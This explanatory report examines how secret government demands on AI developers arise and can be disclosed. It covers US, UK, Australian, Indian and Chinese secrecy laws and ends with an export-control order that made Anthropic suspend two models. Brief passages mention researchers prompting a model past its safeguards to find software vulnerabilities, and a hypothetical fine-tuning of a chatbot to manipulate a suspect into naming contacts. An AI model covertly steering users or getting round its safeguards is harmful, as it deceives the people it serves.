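# How secret government demands on AI developers can be disclosed

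## What a secret demand on an AI developer is

A secret demand is a government order, request or contract term that shapes how an AI developer behaves and that the government does not make public. The developer might be a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which trains large general-purpose models and offers them as chatbots or for use in other firms' software. The government might ask or require the company to change a model's answers, hand over users' conversations or postpone a launch. Sometimes the demand comes with a gag order, a legal ban on telling others about it. In other cases the company is legally free to disclose the demand but may stay quiet because it wants the government's goodwill or business.

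Such demands can affect people in other countries. In *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, Calvet-Bademunt (2026) points out that many companies apply the same policies worldwide, so pressure from one government can change the answers that users get elsewhere. He cites a survey in which about one in five American voters had asked a chatbot about elections and politics. In the 12 countries and regions that he and his colleagues studied, governments often relied on existing national-security or propaganda laws instead of writing new ones for AI. Those laws are public, but it is much harder to find out what officials have asked a particular company to do, as Asare-Kyei (2026) argues in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box*. She sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to advise on content moderation.

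### How a model is made, and where a government can step in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's "weights". Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

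In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they do not (reinforcement learning). They then build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters that block some questions or answers. When they deploy it, they decide whether their own staff, selected customers or everybody may use it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. After launch, developers study how people use the system and keep updating it.

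A government can intervene at any of these points, but the effort and effects vary considerably. Early on, it can forbid or require certain training data, or restrict the supply of chips. An early mistake is expensive to undo because the developer may have to retrain the model. It is easier to change what a model says about one subject during post-training. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a politically motivated change might need only a small file. Adding a filter is simpler still because it doesn't change the weights. At deployment, a government can ask for a delay or a list of approved customers, and once the product is running, it can ask for user records.

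The same report finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and know least about models that companies use internally. Developers already make many decisions without disclosing them, so if one secretly changed its training data or filters at a government's request, outsiders would have little to compare the change against.

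### The forms that government influence takes

In October 2025 the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, civil-society groups, investors and academics, published its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. The brief sorts these interventions into five types: binding ("hard") rules, non-binding ("soft") rules, investment, procurement and use, and informal influence. It also divides the industry into three segments: infrastructure (chips, data centres, energy and other inputs), development (collecting training data and building and testing models), and deployment (what happens once people can use the models). The table gives one of the group's examples for each combination of type and segment.

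| Type of intervention | Infrastructure | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | US export controls on advanced chips | China's requirement that training data carry "core socialist values" | China's requirement that developers file a security self-assessment before deployment |
| Soft rules | Britain's AI Growth Zones for data centres | Singapore's voluntary AI Verify testing tools | The US government's AI Risk Management Framework |
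| Investment | The European Chips Act | Indian funding for translation tools in local languages | South Korean vouchers for small firms that adopt AI |
| Procurement and use | Chinese and Russian local-content rules for hardware the state buys | A US military research programme on explainable AI | A US order restricting federal contracts to AI free of "top-down ideological bias" |
| Informal influence | Chinese officials pressing firms to buy domestic chips | Britain's agreement with developers to test models before launch | A Missouri attorney general's threat to investigate AI firms over alleged political bias |

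Nearly everything in the table is public, which is how the group learned of it. The Global Network Initiative describes informal interventions as "often less-transparent", and adds that proper notice is harder to demonstrate for both soft and informal measures. Legislatures publish statutes, and budgets and tenders usually leave written records, but a telephone call from an official may leave no record. When such a call carries a threat or a hint of one, it is usually called jawboning, which means informal pressure with no binding order behind it.

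The type of intervention is an imperfect guide to secrecy, however. The "binding" category includes both the EU's AI Act, which anyone can read, and court orders to a single company, which a judge may seal. Similarly, a government may publish its general procurement rules but keep the terms of a particular contract secret, and a clause in that contract can shape a model as effectively as a regulation. Whom the government is addressing is a better guide, because it can instruct one firm in private but has to publish a rule for a whole industry so that the industry can follow it.

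A company can challenge a government order in court. It is formally free to refuse a request, but a request gives a judge little to review. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the US government used both within two weeks in June 2026. The government sent Anthropic a binding export-control letter, then asked another developer to start its launch with a small group of partners. Both demands became known almost immediately.

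### Three test cases

Three invented examples show how different these demands can be.

A training demand is a demand that a developer change what its model learns or says. Suppose a ministry of information asks a developer to make its chatbot describe a disputed referendum as lawful and leave out the observers who called it rigged. The developer's staff write several hundred sample answers, fine-tune the model on them and release the result in an ordinary monthly update. Users see a fluent, confident answer and have no reason to suspect that it has changed since last month.

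Real cases of this kind of pressure have become public when the official wanted them to. The Missouri attorney general sent his complaint after a chatbot ranked presidents in a way he called "objectively" wrong. He filed no lawsuit, but FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that the threat alone put considerable pressure on the company to revise its outputs. If he had made the same threat in a private meeting, the public would have seen only the chatbot's later rankings.

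An access demand concerns who may use a model or see its data. For example, a security service might order a developer to identify everyone who asked its chatbot about a leaked defence document in March, and forbid the company to tell those users. The usual police request starts from a named suspect, whereas this one starts from prompts and seeks the people who wrote them. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a real American case in which the government tried to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts he had shared with an undercover FBI officer. She considers that request well scoped, and it helped to solve a serious child-safety case, but she warns that officials could misuse the technique without safeguards.

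What a demand for user data can expose depends on what the company keeps. AI firms may hold prompts, whole conversation histories and inferences about the user, and an AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. A company has much less to hand over if it never stored a conversation, or stored it in a form it cannot link to a person. Governments can also ask for privileged access to the model itself. A US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for such access. Fortune (2026) reported that the scheme could let companies give the government powerful new models up to 30 days before wider release.

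A deployment demand seeks to delay, restrict or withdraw a release. Suppose an official telephones a developer nine days before a launch and asks it to wait two months, because government testers have found that the model can break into hospital software that the vendors have not yet fixed. Outsiders may well notice the delay, but companies postpone launches for many reasons, and an announcement about "further testing" would fit most of them.

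### What the public can learn, and what it can miss

News of a demand can contain three separate facts: that the demand exists, what it says, and whether the company complied. A mechanism that reveals one of these to the public may reveal nothing about the others.

*Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, gives useful terms for the first two. It distinguishes secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon. A secret is shallow when the public understands that officials are withholding a particular item. It is deep when a small group of officials also conceals that it is concealing anything. As Unredacted (2010) points out in a commentary on the article, people can hardly file a records request for information they do not know exists. Asare-Kyei reports several refusals to disclose information, including one by London's Metropolitan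 Police. When the Oversight Board asked about the force's contacts with AI companies, the police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information. Such a reply keeps any secret as deep as the police can make it, because it hides whether the information exists.

A demand is separate from the company's compliance with it. The company can refuse, negotiate, or do more than the text requires. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and the company switched them off for every customer, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains. The order alone would not have shown who lost access.

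People can also observe what looks like compliance without being able to tell whether there was ever a demand. The Associated Press (2026) reported on an Oversight Board study in which Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A secret instruction could produce that pattern, but so could slanted training data or a company's own caution about strict national laws. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) calls the causes unclear. Asking the chatbot does not settle the matter, because the Board says a model's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable even when they sound confident.

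### Why governments keep demands secret, and the case against it

Some reasons for secrecy are good. A suspect who learns that police want his chatbot history can delete files, warn friends or disappear. The wording of a demand can reveal an informant or an interception method, because only a limited number of people could have known what it mentions. In the hospital example, an honest public explanation for the delay would tell criminals where to look before anyone had fixed the software. *Secret Law* (2018), an American law review article, also lists the more general reason that people can work around a rule once they have read it. That could apply even to a training demand. If a government asked a developer to remove instructions for making a pathogen from its training data, publishing the exact list of what to remove would partly defeat the purpose.

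Officials can still check a decision that is kept secret from the public. Deeks (2020) argues that requiring officials to give one another reasons in secret improves their decisions and constrains them, even though outsiders cannot review the reasoning. This benefit depends on an insider having both the standing and the inclination to object.

*Secret Law* also sets out the objections that secrecy threatens individual liberty, thwarts democratic accountability and undermines the separation of powers. International human rights law also counts against secrecy because, as the Global Network Initiative summarises it, a restriction on expression must rest on law that the public can read and that is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) on access to AI models, senators warned that if non-public requirements could cut off a leading model without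 notice, developers might delay releases and customers might avoid American models for critical work. They also insisted that the executive keep Congress fully informed when it uses powers that Congress delegated.

The good reasons for secrecy mostly justify hiding particular details, often for a limited time. Police need to hide the suspect's name until the arrest, and the hospital flaw stops being sensitive once vendors have repaired it. Neither reason justifies permanently hiding that governments make such demands, or roughly how often. Pozen similarly proposes general disclosure in place of specific disclosure as a remedy for deep secrets. The demand in the referendum example is the hardest to defend, since it protects no investigation or unrepaired software and works only as long as users don't know about it.

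### Five questions for any means of disclosure

Company statements, published counts of demands, lawsuits, audits and outside tests can all reveal secret demands, but each has weaknesses. Readers can compare them by asking five questions.

1. Which demands does it cover? A procedure designed around police requests for user data may miss a ministry's letter about training altogether.
2. Is it lawful? The answer depends on the country and on the secrecy statute behind the demand, and a company that faces penalties for speaking will usually keep quiet.
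3. Can outsiders believe it? A developer has commercial reasons to look independent of governments, and officials have their own reasons to deny applying pressure. Evidence that a third party can check counts for more than either side's word.
4. How soon does the news arrive? Someone whose prompts are already in a police file can do less about it than someone who hears beforehand.
5. How much does the public learn? At one end is a bare number, and at the other the text of the demand together with an account of what the company did.

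A disclosure that does better on one of these often does worse on another. An employee who leaks the ministry's letter about the referendum quickly gives the public detailed evidence but may go to prison. A yearly count that the company's lawyers have cleared carries almost no legal risk but would reach readers long after the two-month hold on the hospital model had ended.

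## Working out what the law allows a developer to say

A company that receives a secret demand has to identify the legal instrument behind it before deciding what to tell the public. Its lawyers then check whether the secrecy rule forbids the company to speak, how long the ban lasts and who may know about the demand while it does. The answers vary widely, even within one country. A developer may commit a crime by publishing an order it mistook for a request, or may keep a request secret because it wrongly believes the law requires it to.

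### Demands for user records in the United States

A national security letter (NSL) is an FBI demand for customer records that needs no judge's approval. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2709, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, the FBI can use one to obtain a customer's name, address, length of service and call-billing records if a senior official certifies that they are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The section also mentions the vaguer "electronic communication transactional records", but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2008 that the narrower list is complete. On either reading, the FBI cannot use a letter to obtain what somebody typed into a chatbot. The letter must also specify a person, entity, telephone number or account, so the FBI could not use one to find everybody who asked about the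 leaked defence document in March.

The gag is not automatic. A senior FBI official must certify that disclosure "may result" in one of four harms:

- danger to national security
- interference with a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation
- interference with diplomatic relations
- danger to somebody's life or physical safety

After that, neither the company nor its staff may tell anyone that the FBI sought the records, except the people whose help they need to comply, a lawyer, and anyone else the FBI approves. Those people come under the same ban, and the FBI can demand all their names except the lawyer's.

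Section 2709 sets no end date for the gag. Justice Department procedures from 2015 require the FBI to reconsider it when the investigation closes, and three years after a full investigation opens. A company that wants an earlier review need only notify the government under section 3511 of the U.S. Code, *Judicial review of requests for information*, that it wants a court to review the gag. The government then has 30 days to apply for a court order, and the gag stays in force meanwhile. The judge must uphold it if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the four harms, a standard that companies have challenged in court. If the government asks, the judge reads its evidence without showing it to the company.

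Ordinary criminal investigators use a warrant, subpoena or court order, and can ask a judge for a separate gag. Section 2705(b) of the same title lets the judge forbid a provider from notifying "any other person" about the demand. The judge must find reason to believe that notice "will result" in danger to a person, flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses or some other serious harm to an investigation or trial. "Will" is stricter than the NSL statute's "may", but the last category is broad enough to cover many open investigations.

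The gag lasts as long as the judge considers appropriate. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) noted that Justice Department policy had begun to limit most of these gags to a year, while allowing longer or indefinite ones in "extraordinary circumstances". The statute contains no exception for lawyers or for the engineers who retrieve the data, but judges often write one for legal advice into the order, so a developer has to read both.

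### Whether a chatbot company is a "provider"

A gag order under section 2705(b) binds only a provider of "electronic communications service" or "remote computing service". Both terms come from the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computers in mind. An electronic communications service lets users send or receive electronic communications. The U.S. Code defines a remote computing service as providing the public with "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot company provides either service.

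Riana Pfefferkorn, a surveillance-law specialist at Stanford, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are both "contents of electronic communications" under the Act. She draws on Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who use the law's legislative history to show that a message can qualify even when no second person receives it. She adds that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, although a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as contents. A chatbot user similarly sends text to a company's server, which processes it and sends text back.

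Federal investigators seem to share this view. In the child-safety case mentioned earlier, the Homeland Security Investigations agent who applied for a warrant cited the Act's provisions for both kinds of provider as the source of the court's authority. Pfefferkorn warns against making too much of this, since the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant. There are few other warrants to compare it with. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn relays a Forbes reporter's description of the child-safety warrant as the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, and notes that similar ones may still be under seal. The FBI later obtained a suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot Grok, but that warrant remained sealed, so outsiders could not tell which law it cited.

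The Act's rule on the contents of remote computing covers material that a provider holds "solely" to give the customer storage or processing. The U.S. Code adds the condition that the provider has no authority to access the contents for other services. Some AI companies reserve the right to train new models on their users' conversations, which is arguably a purpose of their own, so one objection is that the rule does not cover those conversations. The objection is weaker for a business customer whose contract forbids training. Even where it succeeds, it excludes certain conversations from one provision and does not change the definition of a provider.

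Another objection is that a chatbot company is a party to the conversation and doesn't carry messages for others. In 2005 a federal court held that the airline JetBlue was neither kind of provider merely because customers could book tickets on its website. The comparison is imperfect because an airline uses its website to sell travel, whereas a chatbot company sells the processing of customers' text. A chatbot therefore fits the label "remote computing service" more naturally than "electronic communication service".

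The definitions apply to particular services, so a company can be a provider for its public chatbot but not for its other work. A model still in training is not offered to the public. A section 2705(b) gag could therefore accompany a warrant for chat histories, as in the access example, but would not apply to an instruction about a training run or an unreleased model.

If chatbot companies fall outside the Act, prosecutors cannot use this gag order against them. Prosecutors could ask a judge to impose one under the All Writs Act, which gives courts general powers, but federal grand jury rules do not require a company that receives a subpoena to keep quiet about it. Users of companies outside the Act would also lose its limits on what providers may hand over, which Pfefferkorn reads as requiring a warrant for prompts and answers. They would depend instead on the Constitution and company policy.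 Coverage by the Act is therefore what best protects chat histories from the government, but it also allows judges to silence the companies. Congress could settle whether chatbot companies are covered. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a 2026 briefing for communications companies, describes a bill, S. 3893, that would extend the wider communications-privacy law to more service providers.

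### Foreign-intelligence orders

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives the government access to the content of communications. For a traditional FISA order, officials must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The U.S. Code then lets the court direct a company to supply "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary to accomplish the electronic surveillance". The company must keep the surveillance secret and disrupt the target's service as little as possible. The court can impose these duties on a carrier, landlord, custodian "or other specified person", so a developer could not avoid them by arguing that it is not a provider.

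Surveillance under such an order usually runs for up to 90 days, or 120 days for a foreign agent who is not a "United States person", according to the U.S. Code. Against some foreign powers it can run for a year, and the court can extend any of these periods. The secrecy duty has no end date. The company must keep its records of the work under security procedures that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence approve. Unlike the NSL statute, the provision does not list anyone the company may tell. A lawyer who appears before the court in a classified matter needs a security clearance.

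Section 702 of FISA let officials watch foreigners abroad without individual court orders. Each year the court approved general procedures, and officials then sent companies secret directives to help with particular targets. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists among the possible recipients both kinds of provider under the Stored Communications Act, whose definitions FISA borrows, and other communications firms with access to messages.

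In April 2024 Congress expanded the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It excluded only dwellings, community facilities, food service establishments and public accommodation such as hotels. Read literally, the new words would cover nearly any AI company with servers, as well as the data centres it rents. Critics argued that the definition could dramatically expand surveillance, as CyberScoop reported. In the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee described a much narrower purpose, which was to cover one type of service that the court had found outside the old definition. The committee expected the government to approach an "extremely small" number of companies. The Justice Department promised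 Congress a classified list of those companies. A developer therefore cannot learn from public law alone whether officials consider it covered.

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but directives already in force continue until their own expiry dates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies remain protected from liability for obeying these directives and can still challenge them before the surveillance court. The government can still ask that court to compel compliance and punish a refusal as contempt. The court accepted similar reasoning in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired. Once the last authorisation ends, officials will generally need an individual order for each target.

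Collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on 20 November that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before then, against opposition from Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups. Congress could renew it through the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. A rival bill, the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), would extend section 702 for four years but repeal the wider definition of a provider.

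### Classified contracts and secret patents

A developer can also accept secrecy by signing a contract. Executive Order 13526, which Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints, sets the rules for classifying national-security information. A company that handles such information agrees to protect it, and its employees sign personal nondisclosure agreements. They may discuss the classified parts only with people who have both a clearance and a need to know, and this applies to the company's lawyers too. The official who classifies the information sets a date for the secrecy to end, normally within 10 or 25 years, though some material stays secret for longer. Even an unclassified defence contract may require the company to get permission before publishing anything about the work.

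This kind of secrecy can hide how a model works as well as how the government uses it. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, testified to a House subcommittee about the government's growing use of private AI. He warned in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) that combining company secrecy with government secrecy could leave independent auditors and people who sue unable to examine training data and decision-making processes. A developer can refuse a contract with classified terms, but once it signs, it has little freedom to describe them. People with authorised access can challenge a classification internally, and ultimately before a government appeals panel. The same executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment.

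An invention secrecy order applies only to patent applications. If an agency decides that publishing an invention could harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. According to an old House report in the Congressional Serial Set, the office had to issue the order when an agency asked and could not lift it until the agency agreed. Over 40 years, the main military review board had requested more than 41,000 orders. In peacetime, an order lasts a year, and the government can renew it every year. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation.

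A patent secrecy order may state who can know about the invention. One wartime order, since released by the NSA, allowed disclosure to federal officials and to the minimum necessary number of other people. Such an order might cover an AI developer's new training method or chip design, but only if the company had tried to patent it. It could not require the company to train anything.

### Confidentiality rules that bind the government

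Some laws with strict confidentiality clauses leave the recipient of a demand free to speak. US export controls work this way. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter to notify it that a named product now needs an export licence. The confidentiality rule in section 4820 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Enforcement*, requires the department to withhold information it obtains through licence applications, investigations and other export-control work, and exempts that information from public-records requests. The secretary of commerce can release it in the national interest, and the responsible congressional committees can obtain it. The rule does not forbid the company to publish the letter, so Anthropic could announce the one it received in June 2026.

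A different secrecy rule could still apply, for instance if the letter contained classified facts. The company's position in court is also weak because the next section of the title exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law under which judges review federal agencies. A company can still argue that the decision was unconstitutional or went beyond the department's legal powers.

The Defense Production Act similarly gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (section 4555) lets officials require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Ignoring such a demand can bring a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. In October 2023, President Biden used the Act to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training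 and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Breaching confidentiality under section 4555 carries the same penalty, and the clause applies to "any person", which might worry a cautious lawyer. But the clause protects information "obtained under this section", which most naturally means what the government has collected from companies, and it does not mention the existence of a demand. A company can also ask for confidential treatment of its own answers, which suggests that the clause is largely for the company's benefit. Section 4555 also gives anyone under subpoena the right to a lawyer.

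### Britain, Australia, India and China

Britain's technical capability notices carry one of the broadest gags. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can require a telecommunications operator to build or keep the ability to assist with authorised surveillance, which can include removing encryption the operator applied. A senior judge must approve the notice. Neither the company nor anyone working for it may reveal the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. The ban has no expiry date and no built-in exception for lawyers. The company can ask the minister to reconsider, in a review that involves a technical board and a judicial commissioner. It can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, as Apple did over encrypted backups.

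Who counts as a provider is easier to determine in Britain. The Act's definition of a communication includes signals between "a person and a thing", which describes a chatbot exchange well, and its definition of an operator includes services that help people create or store communications. A 2024 amendment could also affect releases, because it lets a minister require an operator to give advance notice of certain planned changes to its services. The operator must keep that requirement secret too. The power does not by itself let the minister stop a launch.

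Under Australia's Telecommunications Act, agencies can request a company's voluntary help or issue a compulsory notice requiring it to use an ability it already has or build a new one. The law covers anyone who provides an electronic service with users in Australia. Unauthorised disclosure is punishable by up to five years in prison, but the company may consult a lawyer, tell the people who carry out the work and publish total numbers of requests and notices for periods of at least six months. A notice lasts at most a year unless the company agrees to extend it, but unauthorised disclosure remains an offence after the notice expires. Before a notice to build something new takes effect, the company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. Courts can review whether a notice is lawful.

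In India, section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order an online intermediary to block information on grounds such as national security and public order. Rule 16 of the 2009 blocking rules requires "strict confidentiality" about requests, complaints and the action taken. It doesn't specify whom it binds, contains no exception for lawyers and sets no end date. An executive who fails to comply with a blocking order risks up to seven years in prison. A government committee reviews the orders, and a company can petition a High Court. It is unclear whether section 69A covers a company whose model writes the text, because the term "intermediary" fits search engines and social networks more easily.

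China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Some lawyers read this as an open-ended duty to obey. Others stress the words "in accordance with law" and treat the article as a general principle that other laws must make specific. A company that receives a secret instruction has little opportunity to test either reading in public. The 2023 rules on generative AI are more concrete, and let regulators require a company to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Their confidentiality clause binds the officials and institutions that carry out the inspection, but state-secrets law can still stop the company from speaking.

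### Could any of them compel a change in training?

Most of these instruments are designed to obtain information, and they would have to be read broadly to give the government power over what a model learns. An NSL yields records, and a warrant under the Stored Communications Act yields stored data. FISA requires technical assistance, but only where it is necessary for surveillance. In the referendum example, fine-tuning a chatbot to call the vote lawful would not help anyone intercept anything. The same objection applies to a British notice, which must serve authorised surveillance.

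Another kind of training demand is harder to dismiss. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a developer to fine-tune its chatbot to draw a suspected foreign agent into naming his contacts. The government could argue that FISA does not limit the technical methods of assistance, and that a telephone company also changes its equipment when it installs a wiretap. The developer could answer that the model would steer the conversation, while a wiretap only records it, and that the law requires minimal interference with the service. Its argument would be strongest if all customers used the same weights, because the change would then affect people whom no court had approved as targets. If the developer could give the suspect alone a separate version, this part of the argument would be much weaker.

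Some lawmakers want clearer limits on what agencies can ask companies to do. According to a summary on Congress Docket, one 2026 bill, S. 4082, would require technical assistance directed under section 702 to be necessary, narrowly tailored and free of undue burden on the company and its other customers. The company would not have to comply until the surveillance court had explicitly approved the method. A judge would therefore have to consider the altered chatbot before the company had to build it.

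The Defense Production Act offers the US government a more plausible route. Besides demanding information, the president can require a company to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Developers already sell customised models, so officials could argue that fine-tuning one for the military is an ordinary order. A developer could reply that the Act's regulations let a company reject an order for a product or service it does not supply, and that a model without its usual safeguards is a new product. Both arguments have some merit. Even if the government won, it would have a strong claim only to its own version of the model, and its case for changing the chatbot that the public uses would be weak.

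A US agency could instead pay for the referendum answer under a contract, or make an export licence conditional on it, but it would face other obstacles. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on covert propaganda, and the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a company express an official view. It is unclear how far this First Amendment protection extends to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers argue that choosing training examples is like editing, while their opponents say a chatbot is a product that generates words no person chose.

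Australia's statute is worded more broadly than its American and British counterparts. It lists modifying "any of the characteristics of a service" as a kind of help, which could describe fine-tuning. The notice must still be reasonable and proportionate, and must serve a purpose such as investigating serious crime or safeguarding national security. The Act's best-known safeguard is a ban on building systemic weaknesses. That ban protects encryption and other electronic security, so it might not prevent a change that only made a model's answers less accurate. The purpose test is therefore the better defence against the referendum demand.

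India's government could use its blocking power to make a developer stop its chatbot from mentioning observers who called a vote rigged, if the developer counts as an intermediary. A filter would be enough to comply, although the developer might choose to retrain the model. It would be much harder for the government to justify ordering that the chatbot say the vote was lawful, because the power is one to block information.

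China has the clearest legal basis for a training demand. Its generative-AI rules include the "core socialist values" requirement, and under them a provider that finds illegal content must also stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. Although these rules are public, an official's instruction about a particular answer does not have to be made public.

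In the United States, then, an official who wanted the referendum answer would probably have to rely on persuasion, money or threats. If no statute authorizes a request or threat, the developer usually has no statutory duty to keep it secret, and could publish it unless it had signed a contract promising silence. Similarly, export controls could restrict foreign access to the model that can attack hospital software, but a telephone call asking the developer to hold that model for two months creates no legal duty to keep the call secret.

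### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Power | Gag on the recipient | Duration of the gag | Route of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter | Subscriber and billing records | Yes, after FBI certification; lawyers and necessary staff may know | No fixed end; periodic FBI review | Federal district court; government must apply within 30 days of notice |
| Section 2705(b) order | Silence about a warrant, subpoena or court order | Yes, if the company is a covered provider | Set by the judge; policy limit of about a year, with exceptions | The court that issued the order, then appeal |
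| Traditional FISA order | Communications and technical assistance | Yes | No stated end | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |
| Section 702 directive | Help with surveillance of foreigners abroad | Yes | No stated end; collection can run to March 2027 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |
| Classified contract | Whatever the parties agree | Yes, for classified terms | Often 10 or 25 years, sometimes longer | Internal classification challenge; contract dispute |
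| Defense Production Act | Information; priority for defence contracts | None in the information section | None | Federal district court |
| Invention secrecy order | Silence about a patent application | Yes, apart from permitted disclosures | One year, renewable | Secretary of commerce; compensation claim |
| Export-control letter | A licence requirement | None; the confidentiality rule binds the government | None | Limited; constitutional and excess-of-power claims |
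| UK technical capability notice | Ability to assist with surveillance | Yes, unless the minister gives permission | No stated end | Minister's review; Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
| Australian assistance or capability notice | Technical help, including changes to a service | Yes; lawyers, necessary staff and total counts exempt | Continues after the notice expires | Expert assessment for new capabilities; courts |
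| Indian blocking order | Blocking of information | "Strict confidentiality"; the rule names no one | No stated end | Government committee; High Court |
| Chinese intelligence request | Support and cooperation | Yes, for intelligence secrets | No stated end | Little independent review |
| Chinese generative-AI rules | Content controls, retraining and inspection | No general gag; state-secrets law may apply | Depends on the secret | Administrative appeal or lawsuit |

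## Announcing orders and requests that carry no gag

When a developer is legally free to discuss a demand, its interests largely determine what the public hears. Its executives can publish the demand, tell their staff, tell Congress, report it to investors or keep quiet. Companies often combine these responses, and they change course as a dispute develops.

A public statement reaches everyone at once. Customers who have lost a product learn who was responsible, and some of them may sue or lobby. But a statement can embarrass officials who grant a licence or contract the company still needs, and both sides will find it harder to back down once they have taken public positions.

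Executives can rarely avoid telling some of their staff, because the engineers who have to delay or alter a product will ask why. A memo lets executives tell staff without openly confronting the government, but one sent to thousands of employees may well reach a journalist. Telling Congress suits a company that fears a public quarrel, because members can question officials and hear classified details in closed session, but the public may then hear nothing for months. A securities filing is the most reliable of these for an outside reader, because false statements in it expose the company and its executives to liability, but it covers only what matters to investors.

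A developer can sometimes get better terms from the government by staying quiet about a request. In the spring of 2026, Trump administration officials became concerned that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. The officials considered export controls but held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. Anthropic had disappointed one customer but avoided a formal order, and the truce lasted a few weeks. The public knows about it only because the Washington Post found out.

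### "Is informed" letters

Exporters can usually look up in the regulations whether a product needs a licence. But an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, binds a single company even if the product appears on no public list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not publish these letters and that they often come before a broader public rule.

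BIS has come to rely more on these letters. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) described them as rare, but a year later Export Compliance Daily (2023) quoted a trade lawyer who was seeing "more and more" of them, and reported a complaint that companies were not being treated equally. The letters are also quick to issue. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July 2026 that they do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also confirmed that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review. Officials elsewhere in government therefore had no guaranteed chance to object to it.

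### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

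The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

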